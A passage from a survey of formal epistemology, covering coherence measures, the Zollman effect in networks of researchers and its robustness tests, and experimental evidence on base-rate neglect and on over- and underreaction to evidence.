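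Konek proposes to measure practical value by how much a person loses, on average over possible decisions, by acting on their credences. Some path towards coherence will still improve both accuracy and practical value if the two measures are similar enough. Konek proves this for a single claim and its denial, but does not fully defend the assumption that the measures are similar.

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, accepts the argument from sure losses, but doubts that we can judge which of two people is more rational by comparing how incoherent they are, because the comparison can reverse when they learn something. For example, a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Ann's credences in these two hypotheses are 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to 1.1, and Bob's are 0.2 and 1.0, which sum to 1.2, so Ann is closer to the coherent total of 1. Each then multiplies every credence by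 the probability of what they see. If the coin lands heads, Ann's credences sum to 0.83 and Bob's to 0.28, so Ann is still closer. If it lands tails, hers sum to 0.27 and his to 0.92, so Bob is now closer. Both follow the same rule in either case, so it seems odd that who is more rational should depend on luck.

In Babic's example, the two people spread their credence over every possible bias of the coin, and one of them begins with credences whose total is infinite. Statisticians use such priors, but only because they expect the data to make the total finite.

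The reversal depends on Ann and Bob leaving out the usual last step of Bayes' rule, which is to rescale the credences so that they sum to 1. Without that step, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. For example, an observer who gives each of Edwards's urns a credence of 0.5 and draws one red chip would be left with credences of 0.35 and 0.15. Babic replies that rescaling would erase all of Ann's and Bob's incoherence at the first toss, leaving nothing to compare. That is a fair point against using these measures to follow people over time, but it does not affect the advice to Joshua, which concerned his credences before the toss. Babic leaves open how incoherent people should update. Without a rule for that, such people can use De Bona and Staffel's theorem to make their present credences more coherent, but not to learn from new evidence.

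## How can a real failure be told from an artefact of the model?

Many of the failures in the last three sections depend on details that the model's builder had to choose, so they may be artefacts of those choices. For example, the easy points in the regression lay exactly at zero, and Ada and Ben's source was as unreliable when lying as it was reliable when honest. Researchers test for artefacts with robustness analysis, changing a model's parameters or assumptions and checking whether the result still holds.

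The easiest parts of a model to change are its numerical settings. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, calls varying them sensitivity analysis. This shows which settings produce the result, but not whether real cases have those settings. A result that holds for only 5% of the settings tried could still hold for most real cases, if most real cases have settings within that 5%.

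A researcher can also replace a false assumption with a more realistic one. If the result disappears, it depended on the assumption, and there is little reason to expect it where the assumption is badly wrong. It helps to replace assumptions one at a time, because otherwise it is hard to tell which change mattered. But if either of two false assumptions is enough to produce the result, it will remain when each is replaced separately, and so look more robust than it is.

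If a result also appears in a model with a very different structure, it is less likely to come from an unnoticed assumption in the first model. But the agreement provides little evidence if both models share a false assumption. Šešelja warns that even a result that has survived many tests may depend on an assumption nobody has varied yet.

Researchers can compare a model with data by checking its assumptions, the numbers they feed into it or the outcomes it predicts. A match in outcomes alone is weaker evidence than it seems. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes experiments in which people privately draw marbles from a bag and then announce, one after another, which colour they think is more common. As Bayesian models predict, the groups waste much of their members' information because people copy earlier announcements. But the individuals don't behave quite as the models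 assume. For example, they pay for private draws more often than a Bayesian would.

One model of scientific research has gone through all of these tests.

### Scientists who share their results

Angere and Olsson (2016) describe the common-sense view that a group becomes more competent the more its members can communicate. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a reason to doubt this view in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. The paper opens with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Researchers A, B, C and D have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is better. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D test the new one.

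The new treatment is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Each result is 1.5 times as probable if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. If all four researchers hear about both results, their odds that the new treatment is better fall by a factor of 2.25, and their credences drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it. They learn nothing about it from work on the old treatment, so they never discover their mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D's credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have run another experiment.

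The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process over many rounds. The old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that the new method's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new method is better. In every round, researchers whose credence is above 0.5 try the new method 1,000 times, and the others use the old one. The researchers then see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update by Bayes' rule. The simulation ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is practically certain that the new one is better.

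The researchers apply Bayes' rule only to results they see directly. They infer nothing from a neighbour's decision to switch methods, although it could be evidence about results from further away. A fully Bayesian researcher would use that evidence, which might reduce the difference between networks.

Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member also exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs at each network size, the cycle led to the better method most often and the complete network least often. With ten researchers, the success rates were about 97% for the cycle and 89% for the complete network. The complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

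A short calculation explains the 89%. Everyone in a complete network sees the same results, so the group abandons the new method only when its most optimistic member does. Suppose that person starts with odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. When a hypothesis is true, the chance that the odds on it ever fall by a factor of 9 is at most one in nine, and it is close to one in nine if each round changes the odds only slightly. Averaging over the random starting credences gives this approximate rule for a group of N researchers:

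chance of abandoning the better method = 1 ÷ (N − 1)

For ten researchers this is 11%. In a cycle, one researcher's bad luck directly affects only three people. The others may continue testing the new method, and their results can later persuade those who gave up to try it again. Sharing does harm later, because people who have seen the same evidence tend to give up at the same time, and then nobody produces more evidence. It does not make anybody's credence less reasonable given the results so far.

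Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers. The share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and networks with a smaller share succeeded more often. It made no difference whether some members had many more links than others. Success rates for six researchers lay between 80% and 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand, so a slightly more reliable network could take much longer to succeed.

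### Changing the numbers

Zollman wrote that the three networks would keep the same order for any setting of the parameters. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) checked this over a much wider range of settings, running the model at least 10,000 times at each one. It calls the cycle's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect.

They first made the new method better. The table shows the results for ten researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, and how informative one batch is.

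| New method's success rate | Typical effect of one batch on the odds | Batches with more failures than successes | Cycle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | multiplies them by 1.008 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | multiplies them by 2.2 | 25% | under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | multiplies them by 150 | 5% | none |

In Zollman's original setting, a batch of 1,000 trials provides almost no information about which method is better. If the new method instead succeeds 52.5% of the time, one batch is usually enough to show which is better, and it no longer matters who sees the result.

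Rosenstock and colleagues then kept the success rate at 51% and varied the batch size from 10 trials to 10,000. The effect was larger with smaller batches. Someone who reviews the evidence after every 10 trials may give up during a short unlucky streak. If they wait for 10,000 trials, the other results will usually outweigh such a streak before they make a decision.

The effect shrank in larger groups. With the original success rates and 100 researchers, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle took 1,977. The rule of 1 ÷ (N − 1) predicts a failure rate of about 1% for the complete network, close to the simulated 0.88%. In a group this large, at least one person is almost certain to start out extremely optimistic and keep testing.

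The effect never reversed at any setting, so Zollman may have been right about the order of the networks, even where the differences were too small to detect. But it was noticeable only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small batches or nearly equal methods. Evidence is scarce in these situations, so it is odd to advise people to ignore some of it. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend instead that some researchers keep investigating both methods, or that the community demand more data before it drops one. Either would prevent a hasty decision while letting everyone use all the results. In a 2016 draft, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but in the published version they say only that their results should lower our confidence in the effect "to some degree".

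The milder wording seems right. The effect is absent from most of the settings they tried, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how real research problems are distributed among those settings. Their results also bear on how much the effect matters, which depends on why a problem is hard. In Zollman's original setting, the methods are almost equally good, so a community that chooses the worse one loses only one success in every thousand attempts. The loss is more serious when a problem is hard because the batches are small.

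### Changing the assumptions

In *Robustness and idealizations in agent-based models of scientific interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2020) started from a version of Zollman's 2010 model, in which researchers estimate the success rates of two rival theories. They let the better theory become more successful over time and the worse one less so, as might happen when scientists develop a treatment. Every group in this modified model eventually finds the better theory, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long that took.

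With only this change, the cycle still did better than the complete network. Frey and Šešelja then added other features of real research. In one version, scientists switch theories only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds. In another, they treat two theories as equally good unless the estimated success rates differ by at least 10 percentage points. Either change alone removed the cycle's advantage, and sometimes the complete network did better. A third change, which let scientists improve their work in response to criticism, did not remove the advantage by itself.

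The 10-point margin is a hundred times the initial difference between the theories, so a scientist who uses it will hardly ever switch because of early bad luck. Waiting ten rounds has a similar, weaker effect. Both changes are versions of the remedy Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. Like a sparse network, they keep somebody working on the better theory until the bad luck has passed, so a community that already has one of these safeguards gains little from adding another.

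The answer also depends on what is measured. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja looked only at runs in which both theories had supporters at the start, and measured how long the whole group then spent on the worse theory. The cycle did better by that measure in every version they compared, including the one with cautious scientists. But making the scientists cautious could help more than changing the network.

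### Other kinds of model

Some quite different models produce results similar to Zollman's. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a model in which people search a large "landscape" of possible solutions, where a series of small improvements can end at a solution that is good but not the best. On complex problems, well-connected groups settled on one approach too early, and less connected groups found better solutions.

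Šešelja points out that both models assume scientists learn nothing about other options while working on one. Real scientists often learn about a rival theory while working on their own, for example when they find an anomaly that only the rival can explain. AnneMarie Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Christian Straßer built a model in which theories consist of arguments that can attack one another, so work on one theory can expose problems in another. In that model, more communication helped under a variety of conditions. Scientists in sparse networks often missed the arguments against a theory and so overrated it.

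Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld found a related result in 2016. The researchers in their model usually choose the method with the best record but sometimes try the other one. The cycle did better than the complete network when they rarely tried the other method, and worse when they often did. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the problem became easier.

The danger of abandoning a better option holds up much better under these tests than the benefit of sparse communication does. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) model customers who learn from reviews and choose whatever seems best to them, without regard to what others could learn from their choice. They prove that the danger arises for a wide range of behaviour, not only for customers who follow Bayes' rule, as long as each customer's estimates stay within a reasonable margin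 of the evidence. *Bandit Social Learning Dynamics with Exploration Episodes* (2026) extends the question to customers who each make a short series of choices and so have some reason to experiment. Its main result is that a little exploration by each customer is still not enough to remove the danger.

### Ulcers and experiments

The usual real-world example of the Zollman effect is research on stomach ulcers. In the traditional account, some doctors in the early twentieth century blamed bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported finding no bacteria in the stomach lining. Research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers then stopped for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause. Zollman suggested in 2010 that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard about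 Palmer's study.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims to have found the responsible bacteria had failed to replicate, and surgeons were having success with an operation that reduced stomach acid. Many doctors also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress, so they were not choosing between just two theories. If this history is right, Palmer's study cannot have caused the abandonment, however widely people shared it.

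Even on the traditional account, the example fit Zollman's model only loosely. In the model, misleading results arise only by chance, and further trials tend to correct them. Palmer used a staining method that was unsuitable for detecting these bacteria, so repeating his study with the same method would probably have given the same wrong answer. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find. This leaves the model without a clear case in the history of science, though it does not refute the model.

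Experiments with groups of people give mixed results. In 2008, Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone asked volunteers in networks to search for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported in 2016 that partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones because their members kept trying different solutions. But Mason and Duncan Watts concluded from a 2012 experiment that better-connected groups did better, even on a kind of problem that researchers had expected to favour poorly connected ones. Šešelja describes this result accurately, while Zollman's 2025 survey wrongly lists the experiment among those in which limited information helped.

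Šešelja attributes the difference to the tasks. In the 2012 experiment, people could copy a good solution and keep searching for a better one. In most of the experiments that support Zollman, as in the models, using one option comes at the expense of learning about others, so these experiments are less independent of the models than they appear. They also involve many possible solutions, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model choose between two methods, so the experiments test the general idea more than the model.

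In another experiment, Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson found in 2015 that groups with fewer links made more accurate estimates than fully connected ones. This looks like support but probably has a different cause. The participants only exchanged opinions and gathered no new evidence, so the groups cannot have done better by continuing to test an option that others would have abandoned.

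### What can such a model show?

Philosophers use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how something could happen, whether or not it did. Such an explanation is valuable when people think the thing is impossible. Rosenstock and colleagues give the example of W. V. Quine, who argued that words cannot acquire conventional meanings unless people already have some linguistic convention. Brian Skyrms later built models in which signals acquire meanings through simple learning. A single working model is enough to answer Quine, even if the result disappears under other settings.

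The four medical researchers in Zollman's model can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that sharing more results always makes a group of sensible researchers more likely to find the truth. Nobody needs to check how common groups like this are, because the claim is about every group of sensible researchers.

Frey and Šešelja reply that showing a mere possibility can be worthless. They borrow the economist Paul Pfleiderer's parody of a model that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, lost jobs and every other harm from alcohol, and therefore implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how much to drink. They think a possibility is useful only if it helps us work out what would happen under other conditions.

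The dispute extends beyond this case. Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that we can learn about the world from a minimal model if it gives us reason to doubt that something is impossible. A minimal model is one that nobody has shown to resemble anything real. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), Roberto Fumagalli objects that defenders of this view have not explained which features of such models we are supposed to learn about real things from. The objection is strong when someone uses a minimal model to explain an actual event, such as the neglect of bacteria in ulcer research. It is much weaker against a counterexample to a claim about every possible group, because that claim covers imaginary groups as well as real ones. But few people who run a laboratory or a funding agency need to know whether communication helps in every possible group.

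Most philosophers who work on these models want them to show more than a bare possibility, but don't expect them to explain actual events. Rosenstock and colleagues describe Zollman's model as a "how-potentially" story, which identifies something that might happen in real communities and is worth investigating. They think robustness matters for this purpose, because a fragile effect is a poor guide to what researchers should investigate. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that for some purposes it is enough to show that a model's assumptions are plausible. Emrah Aydinonat, Samuli Reijula and Petri Ylikoski treat models as tools for argument, and think we should judge related models together, because later models can strengthen or limit an argument based on an earlier one.

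Šešelja shows what that approach adds to Zollman's original result. Zollman showed that a community could abandon the better of two hypotheses because its members shared too much, but not when this would happen. Follow-up studies found that it happens only when the problem is hard, nothing else keeps scientists working on different hypotheses, and work on one hypothesis reveals little about its rival. There may be other conditions that nobody has found. Knowing some of the conditions makes the effect a candidate mechanism, meaning a possible cause that a historian or an experimenter can look for by checking whether those conditions hold.

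### Verdicts on the Zollman effect

The benefit of restricting communication depends on these conditions. The loss of a good option is a more general problem, and it is a real failure, though not of Bayes' rule. The researchers' credences are reasonable given the results they have seen, as were those of the single reasoner who gave up on the better option. They go wrong because they all work on whichever method currently looks best. Calculating more accurately would not help, but requiring some of them to keep testing the less popular method would.

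Restricting communication is one way to achieve this, and it works in Zollman's original setting. But it is poor general advice for scientists because it is slow, helps little or not at all when evidence is plentiful, and can do harm when scientists learn about rival theories from one another's work.

The clearest artefact in this literature is Zollman's 2010 finding that the complete network became more successful than the cycle when researchers began with extreme opinions. Frey and Šešelja point out that this reversal arose only because he stopped the simulations after 10,000 rounds. Such stubborn researchers keep pursuing both theories for a very long time, and they take longer to agree in a sparse network. If the simulations run long enough, every network settles on the better theory.

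## Do people's errors with urns recur in everyday and professional judgement?

The simulated researchers in Zollman's model always apply Bayes' rule correctly to the results they see, but real people often don't. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips began measuring how far people depart from the rule, and psychologists ran dozens of similar experiments over the next decade. Most of these posed problems like Edwards's two urns, where the correct answer is 97% but people usually say 70% or 80%.

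One reason seems to be that people look at the wrong feature of the sample. Under Bayes' rule, only the surplus of one colour over the other matters. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. They told some people that a sample contained four *a*'s and two *b*'s, others eight and four, and others forty and twenty. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. Two thirds of the cards were *a*'s in every sample, and people apparently based their answers on that proportion. In most later experiments the size of the sample had some influence, but less than the proportion did.

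### Estimating the size of the errors

Grether's formula raises the likelihood ratio to the power c and the prior odds to the power d. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

A researcher can then estimate c and d by regression, which finds the values that best fit a large set of answers. Psychologists call a d below 1 "base-rate neglect", because the prior is often a base rate, such as how common a disease is.

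Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers on problems with two urns. When the urns were equally likely, the average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. In Edwards's problem, these values give answers of 66% and 78%, close to what people usually say. The average d was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment, so people still neglected priors when paid. In eight other papers, people revised their credences after each new piece of evidence, and the averages were 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d.

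These numbers describe answers to particular problems, not fixed traits of the human mind. When people saw only a single chip, for example, the average c was 0.70, compared with 0.20 overall. The averages also hide large differences between people. In several experiments, between a third and a half of the participants did not change their credence after a given piece of evidence. If half of a group ignores the evidence and the other half uses it perfectly, the average c is 0.5, although nobody has a c of 0.5.

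Base-rate neglect can make favourable evidence lower a person's confidence. In a 1992 experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, one urn was 60% red and the other 40% red, and the prior probability of the redder urn was 90%. Six red chips in ten draws should raise this to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. In 1977 Charles Troutman and James Shanteau asked people to revise their credences after a "sample" of no beads. The average credence still fell, from 69.9% to 66.9%.

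### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people saw twelve chips drawn from one of two urns and judged the probability that they came from the urn with more red chips. In some problems the urns were 60% and 50% red, so the draws were weak evidence of which urn they came from. In others the urns were 60% and 25% red, so the draws were much stronger evidence. When seven of the twelve chips were red, the median answers were 55% for the similar urns and 60% for the dissimilar ones, while the correct answers were 54% and 95%. When ten were red, the median answers were 85% and 90%, and the correct answers were 80% and 99.9%. People gave nearly the same answers for both pairs of urns, so they overreacted slightly when the urns were similar and underreacted badly when they were dissimilar.

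This matters for the common belief that people underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that in earlier experiments with one draw from a pair of mirror-image urns, the draw always had at least a 60% chance of pointing to the right urn. They tested 500 people with sixteen strengths of evidence, some far weaker. A computer chose one of two decks at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck.

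If "strength" is the size of the log likelihood ratio, a simple curve fits the average answers well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table gives the answers that this curve implies.

| Correct credence after one card | Credence implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. The overreaction to weak cards is small, about a percentage point per card, but it could matter to somebody who follows a steady stream of weak news, such as daily polls or share prices.

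It also affected what people bought. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) let participants buy up to three cards before guessing. Most bought at least one when the cards were so weak that the best choice was to buy none. When the cards were strong enough to justify buying all three, 81% bought fewer.

Augenblick and colleagues think that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. If so, people with rougher estimates should make larger errors, and several comparisons support this. Participants took a test of careful thinking made up of three questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who got all three right overweighted weak cards and underweighted strong ones less than those who got none right. Participants also improved with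 practice over the twelve rounds. A dislike of saying "50%" doesn't explain the errors, because 96% of those who saw a completely uninformative card said 50%.

### What makes a problem hard

Evidence from two sources can be hard to combine even when each source is easy to understand. Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, describe a project that is equally likely to fail or succeed. A source that is right 85% of the time predicts failure, and one that is right 80% of the time predicts success. The probability of success is then 41%. If the sources are instead right 97% and 92% of the time, it is only 26%. The accuracies look about equally close in both cases because they differ by five points, but 97% means odds of 32 to 1 and 92% means odds of less than 12 to 1.

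In their experiments, errors grew when both sources became more accurate with the gap between them held fixed, and also when the gap widened. But when people had only one source and an even prior, the vast majority gave the right answer, even when it was close to certainty. That seems to conflict with the underreaction to strong cards. The results probably differ because a source's stated accuracy is itself the answer when the prior is even, whereas Augenblick and colleagues used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards, partly to make the mental arithmetic uncertain. Some of the underreaction in card experiments may therefore come from the difficulty of working out how strong a card is, and would not recur where someone states the strength.

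When the two reports arrived one after the other, people gave too much weight to the later one. Agranov and Reshidi found that it is best to present both at once for easy problems, but better to present them in sequence for hard problems, because the extra weight on the later report can be made to offset the other error. This makes people more accurate, as it did for the reader who underweighted a report and counted it twice.

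Changing the kind of question can even reverse the error. If eight of twelve chips drawn from one of Edwards's urns are red, an experimenter could ask which urn it is, or how likely the next chip is to be red (about 69%). Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, asked both kinds of question after giving people the same information, and found that people underreacted when inferring the hidden state but overreacted when forecasting outcomes. An investor who predicts next year's profits is making a forecast, so answers to the standard urn question may not predict what that investor will do.

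The number of hypotheses may also matter. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which people first simplify a problem by attending to its most salient features and then process the information imprecisely. It predicts underreaction in simple problems with two possible states and overreaction in more complex ones. Nearly all the evidence in Benjamin's pooled estimates comes from two-urn problems, where the model predicts underreaction. For a doctor choosing among ten diseases, it would probably predict overreaction.

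### The cab and the witness

The best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect is a problem about a cab accident. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was green, and tests show that the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. The prior odds on green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to high-school graduates, in work published in 1980, only about a tenth of them came close to that figure. The most common answer, given by 36% of them, was 80%, which ignores the base rate.

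The averages from urn experiments, with c at 0.70 for a single draw and d at 0.60, would have predicted an answer of 48% instead. So the error carried over from urns to the cab problem, but it was much larger there for many people.

Base-rate neglect also depends on details that don't affect the arithmetic. In another version of the problem, the witness didn't see the cab but remembers hearing an intercom, which 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue cabs have. Most of the neglect disappeared. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems. They let a report about this particular cab override a statistic about all cabs, but think two statistics about all cabs deserve equal attention. On this account, people who answer 80% could combine the two numbers if they thought both mattered.

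Agranov and Reshidi's experiments support that reading. They used two sources, 85% and 80% accurate, which pose the same mathematical problem as the cab and the witness, with the base rate turned into a second report. When people received both reports at once, their average answers did not differ detectably from the correct ones. In earlier work, higher payments, repeated feedback and realistic stories had reduced base-rate neglect much less.

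A better-known remedy is to restate the problem in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Of 100 cabs, 15 are green, and the witness would call 12 of them green. The other 85 are blue, and the witness would call 17 of them green. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls green are green, which is 41%. The main calculation now only requires reading off two numbers. Benjamin cites a 2007 review by Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman, who concluded that frequencies weaken base-rate neglect but do not eliminate it. The remedy should work outside the laboratory wherever somebody has counted the cases, but it can't help a juror who doesn't know how often witnesses are wrong.

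### Basketball, betting and share prices

Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 basketball fans to test whether the pattern of over- and underreaction depends on decks and numbers. Each fan saw a situation in a professional game, such as a team leading by one point with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter, and that team's chance of winning. After learning whether the next shot went in, the fan gave a new estimate. Each fan did this four times for each of the four quarters. The correct answers came from an online calculator based on past games. A basket in the last quarter is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first.

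The fans only partly understood this. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and events in the fourth less than two thirds of it. They went from overweighting events to underweighting them around the third quarter. The same error therefore appeared in a familiar task that gave participants no likelihoods to multiply. The result also supports the proposed cause, since fans know that a basket helps the team that scored it but have to guess by how much. The benchmark is good but imperfect, because the calculator's estimates come from historical averages.

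The stakes are higher in real markets, but nobody knows the correct probability that a team will win or that share prices will rise. Augenblick and colleagues use a theorem that doesn't require knowing it. They define the uncertainty of a credence p as p × (1 − p), and the movement of a series of credences as the sum of its squared changes. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence was.

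Suppose a bettor gives a team a 50% chance, hears a report that picks the right winner 60% of the time, and then sees the result. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a credence p, falls from 0.25 to 0. A Bayesian moves to 60% or 40% after the report and to certainty after the result. The squared changes average 0.01 for the first move and 0.24 for the second, and their sum equals the 0.25 fall in uncertainty. For a bettor who jumps to 80% or 20% after the report, the averages are 0.09 and 0.28, which sum to 0.37. Someone who sees only the credences can detect the overreaction from this excess.

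They applied this test to more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market, covering about 260,000 events, and to about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices show the probabilities traders give to different future values of the index. News is usually weak when it arrives long before a game ends or an option expires, and strong when it arrives late. In both markets, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much early on. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by the right amount or too little.

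This is the strongest evidence that an error found with urns recurs when experienced people have money at stake. It is less certain that the cause is the same, because prices reflect traders' attitudes towards risk as well as their beliefs, and the time remaining is only a proxy for the strength of the news. The pattern could also help reconcile two old findings in finance that seem to conflict. After a company announces its profits, its share price tends to keep drifting in the same direction, as if investors had reacted too little, while the market as a whole seems to swing more than the news warrants. Investors may react too little to profits because they are strong evidence about a company's near future, and too much to daily news because most of it is weak evidence.

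### Doctors and other professionals

In 2021 Daniel Morgan and colleagues published a survey in which 553 American clinicians estimated the chance of disease before and after common tests. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, whereas the published evidence put it between 3% and 9%.

The clinicians also overestimated how common the diseases were before any test, so their errors may have a different cause from the similar errors in the cab problem. In the cab problem, people ignore a base rate that the question gives them, whereas these doctors had to supply their own and got it wrong. Suppose a positive mammogram is 20 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without it. A doctor who starts from a risk of 0.3% should then arrive at about 6%, and one who starts from 5% should arrive at 51%. The second doctor has applied Bayes' rule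 correctly to a wrong prior. A large error is therefore not evidence that the cause is the same as in the laboratory. A calculator would not correct it unless it also supplied the base rates.

Other studies of professionals used invented cases. Benjamin cites two experiments in which law students neglected the base rate in the cab problem about as much as other undergraduates did. Benjamin also cites experiments in which school psychologists judged whether children had learning disabilities. When the psychologists received details about the individual child as well as the base rate, they became more confident and less accurate. This is closer to the laboratory error, since they had been given the base rate.

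Familiar settings do not reliably reduce these errors. In a 1982 study, accounting students underreacted less when experimenters described an urn problem as an accounting problem. But Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser reported in 2000 that participants in an experimental market neglected base rates more when they thought of themselves as trading stocks than when they traded on abstract balls and urns.

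### Learning from experience

Experience helps professionals reduce their errors, but what people learn from it can be narrow. In 1975 Michael Donnell and Wesley DuCharme told participants the correct answer after each of 60 urn problems. The participants stopped underreacting, mostly within the first ten problems. But when they were then given a problem that untrained people usually get right, they overreacted. They had learned to give more extreme answers, which helps only when the original answers are too cautious. In a 1988 study, feedback on sixteen versions of a base-rate problem improved people's answers, but the improvement did not transfer to a different task.

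Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, describe an experiment in which participants got feedback over many rounds on a problem with the same numbers as the cab problem. Some participants knew the base rate and the signal's accuracy from the start, and others had to learn everything from the outcomes. Feedback moved the informed group's average answer towards the correct one. But as Agranov and Reshidi report, base-rate neglect persisted despite ample opportunity to learn, and the participants who started without the numbers eventually came closer to the correct answer. The informed participants seem to have formed a wrong idea of the problem at the start and then paid too little attention to evidence against it. When the experimenters showed participants a tally of how often each signal had gone with each outcome, the neglect shrank considerably.

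An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In 1982 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach found that people used base rates if they had watched cases that showed both the base rate and the diagnostic information, but not if they had seen only how common the condition was and had read how reliable the test was.

Christin Schulze and Ralph Hertwig argued more broadly in 2021 that presentation may explain much of why babies and apes often look like good intuitive statisticians in experiments, while adult humans often look like bad ones. Researchers usually let babies and apes watch samples, but describe the probabilities to adults in words and numbers. If that explains much of the gap, we can infer little from errors on described problems about people who learn probabilities from experience. For example, a nurse who has seen a thousand patients may take into account a base rate that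 the same nurse would ignore in a written problem.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but comparisons across separate experiments are weak. Esponda and colleagues found no earlier study that compared description and experience in the same group of people. Everyday experience is also less informative than experience in the laboratory. A doctor rarely learns what happened to every patient who tested positive, and doesn't get a tally of the outcomes. Many professional questions also arrive as descriptions, in test reports or expert testimony, and for these the relevant results are those on described problems.

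### When people care about the answer

People usually have no personal stake in which urn a chip came from, but they may want to believe they are intelligent. Markus Möbius and colleagues gave people an IQ test and then a series of signals, each correct 75% of the time, about whether they had scored in the top half. Participants gave good news 27% of the weight Bayes' rule prescribes and bad news 17%. When the signals were about a robot's score, participants underreacted less, and good and bad news had equal effects in the researchers' preferred sample.

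Urn problems cannot reveal this kind of bias, and researchers do not yet know how general it is. Benjamin counts three economic experiments in which people gave more weight to good news, three in which at least some people gave more weight to bad news, and five that found no difference. No obvious difference in design explains these mixed results. Nearly all the psychology studies find a bias towards good news, but in many of them the participants' own prior beliefs determined whether the news was good or bad, and people with optimistic beliefs might have been more certain of them. The same problem arises with belief polarisation, where people on opposite sides of a question usually differ in more than their wishes.

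### Differences between people

If errors matter in everyday life, people who make fewer of them in the laboratory should do better outside it. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 2007 with 360 adults. Those who scored higher on a set of decision-making tests reported fewer bad outcomes, such as avoidable financial or legal trouble. The correlation was about 0.3, so the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Some correlation remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

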